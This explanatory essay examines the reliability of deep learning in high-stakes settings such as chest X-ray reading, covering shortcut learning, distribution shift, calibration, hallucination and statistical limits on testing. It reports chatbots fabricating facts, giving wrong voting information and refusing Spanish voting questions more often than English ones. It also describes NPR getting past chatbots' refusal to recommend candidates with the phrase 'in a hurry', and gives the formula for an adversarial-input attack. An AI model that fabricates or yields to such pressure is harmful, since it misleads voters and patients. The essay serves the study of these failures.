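# Trusting Deep Learning Where Errors Are Costly: Reliability, Scaling and the Case for Explanation

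## The dispute and its terms

Deep learning is a method of building software by training a many-layered neural network on data. The network learns its behaviour from examples rather than following rules written by a programmer. By 2015 the method had broken records in image and speech recognition. The chatbots and coding agents of 2026 also use it, as do many systems that read medical scans, steer cars and flag suspicious payments.

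Some of these uses are high-stakes settings, where a single error can cause death, injury, loss of liberty or heavy financial loss. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) lists handwriting recognition, sorting images on the internet and online advertising as examples of the problems machine learning was developed for, and in all of them a mistake does little harm. A network that reads X-rays is built with the same methods. It sometimes fails in ways that nobody foresaw, and nobody, including its developers, can fully explain how it arrived at a given output. Much of the argument over trusting deep learning is about which of these two problems to fix first.

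### How a network learns

A network that reads chest X-rays takes in the grid of brightness values that make up the image and outputs a score for each possible label, such as "urgent" and "not urgent". Layers of simple units connect the input to the output. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives from the layer below by a set of weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common choice is f(z) = max(0, z), which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in a review article for *Nature*, compare the weights to knobs that together set how the machine responds to an input. The typical system they describe had hundreds of millions of weights, while large models now have billions or trillions.

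Before training, the scores are worthless. Developers show the network an image that a radiologist has already labelled and compute a number E, the error, which measures how far the scores lie from the right ones. For every weight w, the training algorithm then works out how much E would rise if w went up by a tiny amount, and moves w the other way:

w ← w − η · ∂E/∂w

Here η is a small step size. Backpropagation uses the chain rule to compute all these derivatives in one pass from the output layer back to the input. In practice, the training algorithm takes a small batch of images, averages their derivatives, adjusts the weights and repeats with the next batch until the average error stops falling.

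In an image network, the first layer usually learns to respond to edges, the next to arrangements of edges, and later ones to parts of objects. Engineers do not design these features, and LeCun and colleagues regard this as the key aspect of deep learning.

Language models learn in much the same way, but from a different target. Developers first train them to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, then adjust them by rewarding outputs that people prefer or that a program can check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, points out that the aim of predicting the next word only partly aligns with that of giving accurate, helpful answers.

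In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, contrasts AI systems with ordinary software. A food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a person programmed it to, but nobody programmed a chatbot to write a particular sentence in its summary of a financial document. Amodei borrows his co-founder Chris Olah's phrase that these systems are "grown more than they are built".

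Since there is no specification to check the network against, developers check it against a test set, a group of examples kept out of training, and report how often it gets them right. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, notes that researchers typically make the training and test sets by splitting one collection at random. This is a weakness because any quirk of the collection then appears in both sets. In an example from a later version of the essay, the only orange objects in a collection of photographs are basketballs, so a network may learn to call every orange object a basketball. It would then get an excellent test score but mislabel an orange. This problem is called distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was trained and tested on and the data it receives in use.

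### Capability and reliability

A hypothetical example helps show what a test score leaves out. A hospital takes 100,000 chest X-rays a year, 2,000 of which show an urgent finding. A deep learning system reads every image and misses 5 in 100 of the urgent findings, or 100 patients a year. The hospital will accept missing 1 in 100, or 20 patients.

Suppose this invented system never raises a false alarm. It then classifies 99,900 of 100,000 images correctly, an accuracy of 99.9%, but still misses five times as many urgent findings as the hospital can tolerate. A program that labelled every image "not urgent" would be 98% accurate and would miss all 2,000 urgent findings.

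Accuracy of this sort is a measure of capability, meaning what a system can do at its best or on average. Reliability is how consistently a system performs as required in the conditions of use, and it includes how predictable and how severe the failures are. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, looked at how aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries treat the matter and found four recurring concerns:

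- consistency, or whether the system does the same thing when run again under the same conditions
- robustness, or whether it copes when conditions drift from the normal
- predictability, or whether it can recognise when it is likely to fail
- safety, in the narrow sense of how bad the consequences are when it does fail

They argue that all four are independent of raw capability, so a very capable system can be unreliable while a modest one is highly reliable within its limits.

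Predictable errors are easier to guard against than unpredictable ones, even when the miss rate is the same. If all 100 of the hospital's missed findings came from one portable scanner, staff could solve the problem by reading that scanner's images themselves. They couldn't do this if the misses followed no pattern, because they wouldn't know which images to read again.

Reliability engineering is the practice of setting tolerable failure rates, testing against them and adding safeguards until a system meets them. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, hold that a claim of reliability is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a statement of the operating conditions and documented evidence. The invented hospital would have to define a missed finding, specify which scanners and patients the claim covers, and state how many test cases support it. When somebody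 changes the model or the workflow around it, the affected parts need testing again because the earlier evidence may no longer apply.

Pan and colleagues also insist on testing the whole system, including the people in it. In one of their examples, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The technician's action is wrong, although no single component appears to have failed.

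### Black boxes, interpretable models and explanations

A black box is a model that turns inputs into outputs in a way people cannot follow. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives two possible reasons. The model may be too complicated for any human to understand, or it may be a trade secret, like COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. Deep networks are black boxes because of their complexity. A developer can print out every weight in a network, but people cannot follow how those several billion numbers together produce an output.

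An interpretable model is simple or structured enough that people can follow its actual computation. Rudin doubts that one definition fits every field, but says the developer has usually constrained the model's form, for instance by allowing only a few variables or by forcing the output to rise whenever a certain variable rises. A short decision tree is a typical example. One branch might contain all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150, and a doctor can trace any patient from the top of the tree to the prediction at the bottom.

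A post hoc explanation is an account of a black box's output that a separate method produces afterwards. For an X-ray system, it could be a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the image where changes would most affect the score, or a few past images that the network treats as similar. One advantage is that the network's accuracy is unchanged. The concern is faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes what actually produced the output. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* describes a system in which one model chose actions and a second learned to explain them by imitating human players' explanations. Such explanations can sound plausible and still misstate why the first model acted as it did.

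Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out what the internal parts of a trained network compute. According to *Mechanistic?* (2024), Olah coined the term, which first appeared publicly in a series of blog posts by OpenAI researchers in 2020 and 2021. The first explicit definition, from 2021, compared the work to turning compiled machine code back into readable source code. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes two approaches. Researchers can split the network into components and ask what each one does, or they can start with a concept the network might use and search for components that correspond to it. Many papers now use the term more loosely, for any inspection of a model's insides.

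The older word "interpretability" is in a worse state. In 2016 Lipton complained that it had "no formal technical meaning" and that papers claimed the property without saying what they were claiming. He separated post hoc explanation from transparency, which concerns how the model itself works, and then divided transparency according to what exactly people understand:

| Notion | What it requires |
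|---|---|
| Simulatability | A person can step through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time |
| Decomposability | Each input, weight and calculation has a plain meaning of its own |
| Algorithmic transparency | People understand the training procedure, for example well enough to prove that it settles on a single solution |

A model can have one of these properties and lack another. Linear models, which only add up weighted inputs, are often considered interpretable, and mathematicians can prove how their training will end. But nobody can step through a linear model with many thousands of inputs, and a compact neural network may be easier to follow. Individual weights can also mislead. Lipton points out that the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has information about old age, infancy or weak immunity.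 Humans have none of the three properties. They explain their decisions afterwards, and the process that produces the explanation may differ from the one that produced the decision.

He proposed that anyone who calls a model interpretable should say in which sense. Ten years later, Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, still finds the terminology inconsistent, with some authors distinguishing "interpretability" from "explainability" and others using them interchangeably. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey of the field, distinguishes the terms but then says it will use them loosely. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports interviews with 15 people, of whom 7 considered the terms interchangeable and the rest did not.

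Two careful definitions of these terms can contradict each other. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, call a model interpretable if people can understand or approximate its inner workings, and explainable if they can also connect those workings with existing scientific knowledge. By these definitions, a model generally cannot be explainable without being interpretable. Rudin uses "explainable" machine learning to mean a black box with a second model attached to explain it, so for her a model that is explainable but not interpretable is the ordinary case, and the one she objects to. It is least confusing to keep "interpretable" for models whose computation people can follow, and "explainability" for the general aim of giving people reasons for a system's outputs, by whatever method.

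### Three questions

The dispute is over whether deep learning systems are dependable enough for settings where errors are costly. As of February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that systems had generally become more reliable over the previous year, but that no combination of methods ensured the reliability that critical domains require. That judgement covers general-purpose AI as a whole. An X-ray system in a particular hospital might do better or worse, so its reliability has to be assessed separately.

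Researchers disagree about whether a larger model will make up the difference when a system falls short. Networks have tended to improve with size, data and computing power, and part of the improvement can be predicted from scaling laws, which are equations relating a model's prediction error to those quantities. The psychologist Gary Marcus, however, has claimed that deep learning was hitting a wall. Even if a larger model lowers the average error, the invented hospital may not see fewer misses among the 2,000 images that matter most.

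The dispute is also about whether explanation deserves as much research effort as reliability engineering. Lipton argued early on that if trust is simply confidence that a model will perform well, then a sufficiently accurate model should be demonstrably trustworthy, and interpretability would serve no purpose. He thought the demand for interpretability arises where the test score doesn't reflect the real consequences of using the model. Machine learning researchers publicly debated in 2017 whether interpretability is necessary at all, and the disagreement has since extended to funding and staffing.

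Those who favour explanation, including Amodei, argue that people cannot properly set limits on a system's errors without understanding how it works internally, so they need that understanding before using it where a few mistakes could be very harmful. Those who favour reliability engineering argue that measured failure rates and safeguards can make a system safe enough to use even if no one knows how it computes, and that research should focus on what has shown results.

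The camps overlap somewhat. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that the mechanistic programme has produced almost nothing of value and should get fewer resources. But it still recommends studying the insides of models, at the level of broad patterns of activity across many neurons.

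## Finding out how a deep learning system can fail

Researchers have found several ways a deep learning system with an excellent test score can still fail, and different tests are needed to expose them. The score doesn't show which cases the network gets wrong, or whether the cues behind its right answers will still be present in another hospital.

### Shortcuts

A network may rely on a marker in the corner of an X-ray if the marker predicts disease as well as the lungs do, because nothing in training steers it towards the lungs. Relying on a cue that merely accompanies the right answer is called shortcut learning.

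In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems to test how well a network detects pneumonia in images from a new hospital. They trained the network on pooled images from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health, then measured its AUC, the chance that it scores a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The network's AUC was 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

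Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and only 1.2% of the NIH ones, so the hospital an image came from was a strong predictor of pneumonia. Ranking patients by hospital alone, without using the X-rays, gave an AUC of 0.861. Within a single hospital, where that cue can't help, the network's AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

A second network, trained to identify the hospital, was right for more than 99.9% of the images from those two sites. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Most regions of the image were enough to identify the hospital, so covering the token wouldn't have solved the problem.

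The most convincing evidence is an experiment in which Zech and colleagues changed only where the sick patients came from. Each sample had 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both hospitals had that rate, the network's AUC was 0.739 on images from those two hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on images from those two hospitals, but the network detected pneumonia less well in Indiana, where its AUC fell to 0.641.

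The networks that researchers built in 2020 to detect COVID-19 had an even easier shortcut. Many developers took their positive images from one collection and their negative images from another, so any difference between the collections predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such networks and found that they lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. Saliency maps highlighted the left-right markers. When the researchers swapped these markers between positive and negative images, the predicted odds of COVID-19 moved with the marker, and changed more than when they swapped random patches of the same size.

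They also found that some shortcuts work in more than one hospital. A network can recognise a patient's sex or the direction of the X-ray beam in any hospital, and if either is correlated with the disease in both the training data and the external test data, the network will pass the test without having learned to recognise the disease.

Better data helps. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes detector networks built to look for particular cues in COVID-19 image collections. They found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an open collection from the computer science community, but none in three collections that medical professionals had curated. Those three may still contain other shortcuts that the detectors were not built to find. According to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, more data of the same kind may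 not help at all.

Shortcuts persist in the newest models, which take text and images together. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports tests in which leading models answered image questions without the images. On every benchmark, they kept more than half of the score they got with images. A small model trained only on the text of questions and answers beat all of them, and human radiologists, on a chest radiology benchmark. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, audited six medical question sets for such cues in the questions and assembled 1,000 questions with fewer of them, on which accuracy from the text alone was 5.21%. They caution that the models may still use images some of the time. Even so, a high score on a benchmark that still has these cues is weak evidence that a model can read an X-ray.

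### New places and later dates

Distribution shift can lower performance even when nobody can identify a shortcut. Training fits the weights to one dataset and doesn't constrain what the network does with inputs unlike that data. When Zech and colleagues trained a network on Mount Sinai images alone, its AUC fell from 0.802 at Mount Sinai to 0.717 at NIH. The AUC of a network trained on NIH images fell from 0.750 at NIH to 0.695 at Mount Sinai. Neither network's AUC fell significantly in Indiana, but the Indiana set contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, too few to rule out a moderate drop.

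Pooling results from different sites can hide the loss, which is visible only when the score is calculated for each site separately. The network trained on both hospitals did much worse in Indiana, yet its AUC was 0.934 when the researchers combined the images from all three sites. Indiana's patients rarely had pneumonia, so the network probably raised its combined AUC by rating them as less likely to have it than Mount Sinai's patients.

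For language models, the shift often comes from the passage of time. In an update on its election safeguards, Anthropic explains that its model Claude learns from a fixed dataset and won't automatically know about later events. Web search can provide newer information if the model uses it, so the company wrote more than 600 test prompts about the American midterms to check whether election questions triggered a search. Search makes outdated answers less likely but adds a step that can go wrong.

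### Equally accurate models that behave differently

Two networks can have the same design, training data and test score and still behave differently in use. Training starts from random weights, and many different settings of the weights fit the data about equally well. Developers can't tell these settings apart by test score, so which one they get depends on chance. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*.

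Researchers trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, changing only the random starting point of the last stage of training. The ten performed similarly on photographs from familiar camera types. On a camera type missing from the training data, their AUCs varied significantly more, and two networks whose confidence had matched the outcomes equally well on the familiar cameras now differed in how well it did so.

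The spread was easier to measure with everyday photographs, on which fifty copies of one standard network averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The copies that did best on clean pictures didn't reliably do best on the damaged ones.

Shortcuts can also vary by chance. In a task of scoring how similar two sentences were, D'Amour and colleagues found that some copies of a network tied professions to gender much more closely than others did, while accuracy hardly changed. A hospital that has tested one copy of a network therefore can't assume that a retrained copy will make the same mistakes, even if the supplier reports an identical score. The only way to see the difference is to test several trained copies, or successive versions,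 on inputs unlike the training set.

### Small changes to the input

An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered slightly, perhaps too slightly for a person to notice, in a way that drastically changes the output. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, give such inputs as one reason to stay interested in what a network has learned, even after extensive testing.

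The simplest attack uses the same derivatives as training, but the attacker holds the weights fixed and changes every pixel x to raise the error E:

x ← x + ε · sign(∂E/∂x)

Here ε is a change too small to see. An image of the size Zech and colleagues used, 224 by 224, has 50,176 pixels. Each pixel contributes about ε times the size of its own derivative, and the contributions add up because the attacker chose the sign of every change to push the same way. The effects of random noise of the same strength would mostly cancel out.

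Ordinary test sets contain no altered images, so a weakness that appears only on such images doesn't affect the score. To find it, testers have to compare a model's outputs for an input and an altered copy. Sometimes the output should change. *Medical-Checklist* (2026) pairs each medical image with a correct caption and a copy of that caption with one wrong medical term, to test whether a model detects the error.

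A few ordinary words may be enough to make a chatbot fail. McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes a test of five chatbots that the American broadcaster NPR ran shortly before the November midterms. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), all five at first declined to recommend candidates. NPR got past most of the refusals by adding that the user was "in a hurry", and four of the five produced lists after two or three prompts. OpenAI replied that an experiment designed to elicit a particular response doesn't represent how most voters use ChatGPT. That is a fair point about how often the failure happens, but a rule against recommending candidates "has to work every time", as Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center told NPR.

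### Confident errors

A wrong output does more damage when it comes with high confidence, because staff have no reason to check it. Calibration is how closely a network's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated network gives each image in a large group an 80% chance of being urgent, about 80% of those images are urgent.

A network's calibration can fail when it is used on images from another hospital. A network trained where a third of patients have pneumonia learns to predict it often. When Zech and colleagues tested a network trained on Mount Sinai images on NIH images, the slope of actual against predicted risk was 0.047, where 1 would be ideal, so predicted risk rose about twenty times as fast as actual risk. The NIH network had a slope of 10.4 on Mount Sinai images, so it badly understated how much risk varied among those patients.

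Language models can lose calibration during training. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) attributes such losses partly to human raters, who often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, so training rewards confidence whether or not the model is right. Models may still retain information about whether their answers are right, though. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions and can assess their own answers.

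### Fabrication by language models

Language models sometimes state false details fluently and without warning, which is usually called hallucination. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. The models in the *MIRAGE* tests confidently described number plates, expiry dates and people in images that didn't exist.

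Kalai and colleagues argue that some of this follows from ordinary statistics. They compare writing true statements with the easier task of recognising them. Take a test set that is half genuine text, all of it true, and half plausible falsehoods, drawn evenly from a total of |E|. Any language model can serve as the classifier: a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. They prove that

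err ≥ 2 · err_c − |V|/|E| − δ

where err is the share of the model's output that is false, err_c is the classifier's error rate, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is the difference between the shares of genuine text and of the model's own output that lie above the threshold. Standard training keeps it small.

If the classifier wrongly accepts a share a of the falsehoods, each of those has a probability above 1/|E|, so together they make up at least a share a of what the model writes. If it also wrongly rejects a share r of the genuine text, and δ is small, then about a share r of the model's own output lies below the threshold too. Valid statements make up at most |V|/|E| of that output, and the rest is false. The two contributions sum to a + r, which is twice the classifier's error rate because each half of the test set counts equally.

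Birthdays are hard for a model because no pattern connects a person to a date, and only one of 365 dates is right. The model can know a birthday only from having read it. An old result of Alan Turing's implies that the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data is a good estimate of how much the data leaves out. So if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training.

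This doesn't make fabrication inevitable, since a program that looked up a fixed set of answers and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never fabricate. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites the argument alongside a stronger one from Xu and colleagues, who prove that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. The disagreement seems to depend on whether declining to answer counts as a failure. For a hospital it usually doesn't, if someone else can take the case.

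Later training could teach models to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues think that grading discourages it. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a wild guess has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for such an admission. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) reports a test in which GPT-4o was given 175 medical questions that needed an image, with the images removed. GPT-4o frequently, and correctly, refused to answer, so it scored 3.4%, far below the 20% expected from guessing.

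Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in each question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model with confidence c then has an expected score of c − (1 − c) · t/(1 − t), which is above zero only when c is greater than t. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model that is 80% confident would lose one point on average by answering, so it would score better by abstaining.

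The lower bound is a theorem about the first stage of training. The claim about grading is an inference from incentives, and raters' preference for confident or agreeable answers could contribute as much to the problem. The theory still helps to separate errors that better models fix from errors that they don't. Reasoning can't supply a birthday that the model has never read, but it can correct a miscount. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3", while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, spelled out the word and found one.

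The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) cites monitoring by NewsGuard, which found that leading chatbots made false claims in 35% of their answers to news prompts in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier.

### Seven chatbots and the voting rules

An October 2026 study commissioned by Innovating for the Public Good, an American nonprofit, tested seven chatbots and AI search tools with questions taken from Google's autocomplete suggestions. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and that 5.9% could have misled a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step.

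Results varied more by chatbot than by question. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to a third of voting questions, Microsoft's Copilot to a quarter and ChatGPT to a tenth. The chatbots refused, returned an error message or gave no answer for 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

Anthropic replied that the nonprofit had done part of the research through an API, the interface for software developers, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. This objection is reasonable, since test results matter only if they apply to the system people use. The nonprofit partly answered it by saying it had compared Claude's API and web answers and found them similar. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers to election questions.

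*Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) had reported in September on a study that found nearly a third of chatbots' voting answers incomplete or outdated. Because that figure includes incomplete answers, the lower October figure isn't evidence of improvement. An out-of-date deadline could come from old training data, a failed search or a guess, and the user can't tell which.

### Listing failures and ranking them

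The gap between 13.9% and 5.9% is a reason to sort errors by their consequences before counting them. A hospital could do so in four steps:

1. Write down each wrong output the system could give and the worst harm likely to follow.
2. Go through the mechanisms one at a time and describe how each could produce that output in this hospital, with its own scanners and patients.
3. Test each suspicion. D'Amour and colleagues describe three suitable kinds of test: separate scores for subgroups, scores on deliberately different data, and comparisons between an input and an altered copy.
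4. Rank the failures by harm, then by whether anyone would catch the error in time, and only then by number.

The invented X-ray system from the previous section misses 100 urgent findings a year. Suppose that testing divides them as follows, again with invented numbers:

| Rank | Failure | Test that exposes it | Missed a year | Harm | Would anyone catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Collapsed lung missed when the patient has no chest tube | Separate scores with and without tubes | 15 | Death within hours | Probably not in time |
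| 2 | Urgent findings missed on a new portable scanner | Separate scores for each scanner | 35 | Dangerous delay for very ill patients | Ward doctors, within a day |
| 3 | Pneumonia missed in outpatients | Separate scores for outpatients | 50 | Treatment starts days late | The patient, by coming back |

If the errors were ranked by number alone, missed collapsed lungs would come last. A shortcut that Zech and colleagues warn about causes these errors. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so many training images of the condition show one, and a network may learn to find the tube. It would then miss newly arrived patients who haven't been treated yet.

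The table has no row for fabrication because this system produces only a score. It would need one if the hospital added a language model to draft the reports. Underspecification also has no row of its own, but it is the reason the hospital would have to repeat the tests on every retrained version.

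## Setting a tolerable failure rate and testing for it

A hospital can rank failures by harm to decide which to tackle first, but the ranking doesn't establish how rare each must become. Safety engineers work that out by first deciding how often a harmful outcome may happen across everything in use, then dividing that figure by the amount of use and by the number of systems that could cause the outcome.

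The best-known target, from American guidance for airliners, is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why this target is not excessive, even though a single aircraft would need more than 100,000 years of non-stop flying to reach a billion hours. Over the 30-year working life of a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, a system that just meets the target has about a 1 in 10 chance of causing at least one catastrophe, and an airliner carries many such systems.

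A failure rate per hour suits equipment that continuously controls something dangerous. For equipment that acts only when needed, such as a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system, engineers use the probability of failure each time it has to act. An X-ray reader is closer to the shutdown system, because the important measure is the share of urgent findings it misses.

The invented hospital has an overall limit of 1 miss in 100. It might want a stricter limit of 1 in 1,000 for the failure at the top of its list, a missed collapsed lung in a patient without a chest tube. It should also find out how often its radiologists miss the same findings. Littlewood and Strigini point out that human surgeons fail fairly often, so even a moderately dependable surgical robot could reduce the risk.

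### How many cases without a miss

Suppose a system misses each urgent finding with probability p, independently of the others. It gets through n urgent cases without a miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester picks n large enough to bring this down to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p)

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so n is roughly 3/p. If the true miss rate were p or higher, a run of n tests would produce no misses at most one time in twenty. A tester who sees no misses in n tests can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below p.

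According to the formula, the hospital needs 299 urgent cases to test for its limit of 1 in 100. Only 2% of its X-rays show an urgent finding, so it would have to collect about 15,000 images, which would take eight weeks. A limit of 1 in 1,000 requires 2,995 urgent cases, or about 150,000 images, which would take a year and a half to collect. Radiologists would have to read all the images to find the urgent ones.

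The calculation changes if the system misses a case. The tester then needs n large enough that a system with miss rate p would have at most a 5% chance of making one miss or none:

(1 − p)ⁿ + n·p·(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

| Misses allowed in the test | Urgent cases (images) for a limit of 1 in 100 | Urgent cases (images) for a limit of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 (15,000) | 2,995 (150,000) |
| 1 | 473 (24,000) | 4,740 (237,000) |
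| 2 | 628 (31,000) | 6,300 (315,000) |

The hospital has to choose a row before it starts. If it plans for 299 cases but would extend the test to 473 if it saw one miss, a system with a true miss rate of 1 in 100 has about a 7.6% chance of passing, up from 5%. The risk is greater if a supplier can keep submitting new versions. With ten versions, each with a miss rate of 1 in 100, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes the 299-case test by luck.

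The test is also hard for good systems to pass. One that misses 1 in 200 urgent cases, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 without a miss. A longer test that allows a few misses is fairer to the supplier, but the hospital has to find more urgent cases. A bad system usually fails quickly. The invented system, which misses 5 in 100, would probably miss about 15 of the 299 and has a 95% chance of missing at least one of the first 59.

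These numbers apply to one category of case at a time. A run of 299 mixed urgent findings without a failure might include only a dozen collapsed lungs, far too few to support any strict claim about them. The hospital would need 2,995 collapsed-lung cases without a failure to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, and it might not see that many in decades.

### Rates too low to test

By the same formula, showing that an aircraft system fails less than once in a billion hours takes about three billion hours of testing without a failure. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli examined ways to shorten such a test and found none that helped enough. In their example, a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for more than a million years, on average,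 before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

One shortcut is to fix each bug as it appears, plot the falling failure rate and extend the curve. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which a program's failure probability fell from 0.98 per input to below 0.001 as testers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required rate after 23 bugs. But the later bugs cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

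Another shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the majority's answer. If three versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are unrelated, two will almost never fail together. But it is hard to show that the failures are unrelated. Two versions could fail together once in ten million hours, hundreds of times more often than if their failures were unrelated, and a century of testing would probably not reveal it. When researchers had 27 versions of one program written and ran them on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than they would have by chance.

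Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by a different route. They asked what a person with no other knowledge of a program should believe after it has run for a time t₀ without failing. On one way of representing that ignorance, the probability that it survives a further time t is

t₀/(t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of getting through the next 1,000, so even odds of a billion failure-free hours require observing a billion such hours first. The hospital's evidence is less reassuring when described this way, since after 299 clean cases it has only about an even chance of getting through the next 299 without a miss.

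Strong prior knowledge would shorten the testing time. Bridge engineers have it, because they can design for heavier loads than the bridge will ever carry and expect it to cope with lighter ones. Software has no equivalent of a heavier load, because it fails on particular combinations of inputs and success on one input guarantees little about the next. Littlewood and Strigini were writing about programs that people had designed line by line. A tiny change to the input can overturn a neural network's output, so engineers have even less reason to assume that it will handle similar inputs equally well.

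Software may still be extremely reliable. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, at least until a large outage in January 1990. They argue that nobody could have known this before the switches had been in use for a long time. Aviation regulators accepted that such reliability couldn't be shown in advance. They excluded software faults from the target of one in a billion and based certification on good development practice, which Littlewood and Strigini considered far weaker evidence. The two preferred the approach in British nuclear guidelines, which never assumed that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. The rest of the plant then has to be safe enough to tolerate that failure rate.

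Littlewood and Strigini (2011) argue in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the limit on what anyone can show depends on the system and the evidence available. They therefore reject later readers' view that the argument sets a universal limit. Faster computers had already made much longer simulated tests possible. The doubt is then about the test itself, particularly whether the simulation is realistic and whether the answers used for marking are right.

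Butler and Finelli noted that their objection weakens for systems that receive inputs slowly but can process them quickly in a test. An AI that reads X-rays is such a system. A computer can run a year of stored X-rays in a short time, so the hospital's testing is limited by its supply of urgent cases with trustworthy labels. If radiologists mislabel 1 case in 100, a test scored against their labels can't establish a miss rate of 1 in 1,000.

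### Driverless miles

Cars fall between the hospital and the airliner because injuries are common enough to count, but deaths are rare for each mile driven. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the zero-failure formula to American roads, where human drivers had 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. To show the same for injuries, the fleet would need to drive 3.9 million miles without one, which would take two months.

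These distances are minimums because they assume no failures. If the cars do have fatal crashes but are 20% safer than people, they would have to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference. If they are 5% safer, they would have to drive 215 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release.

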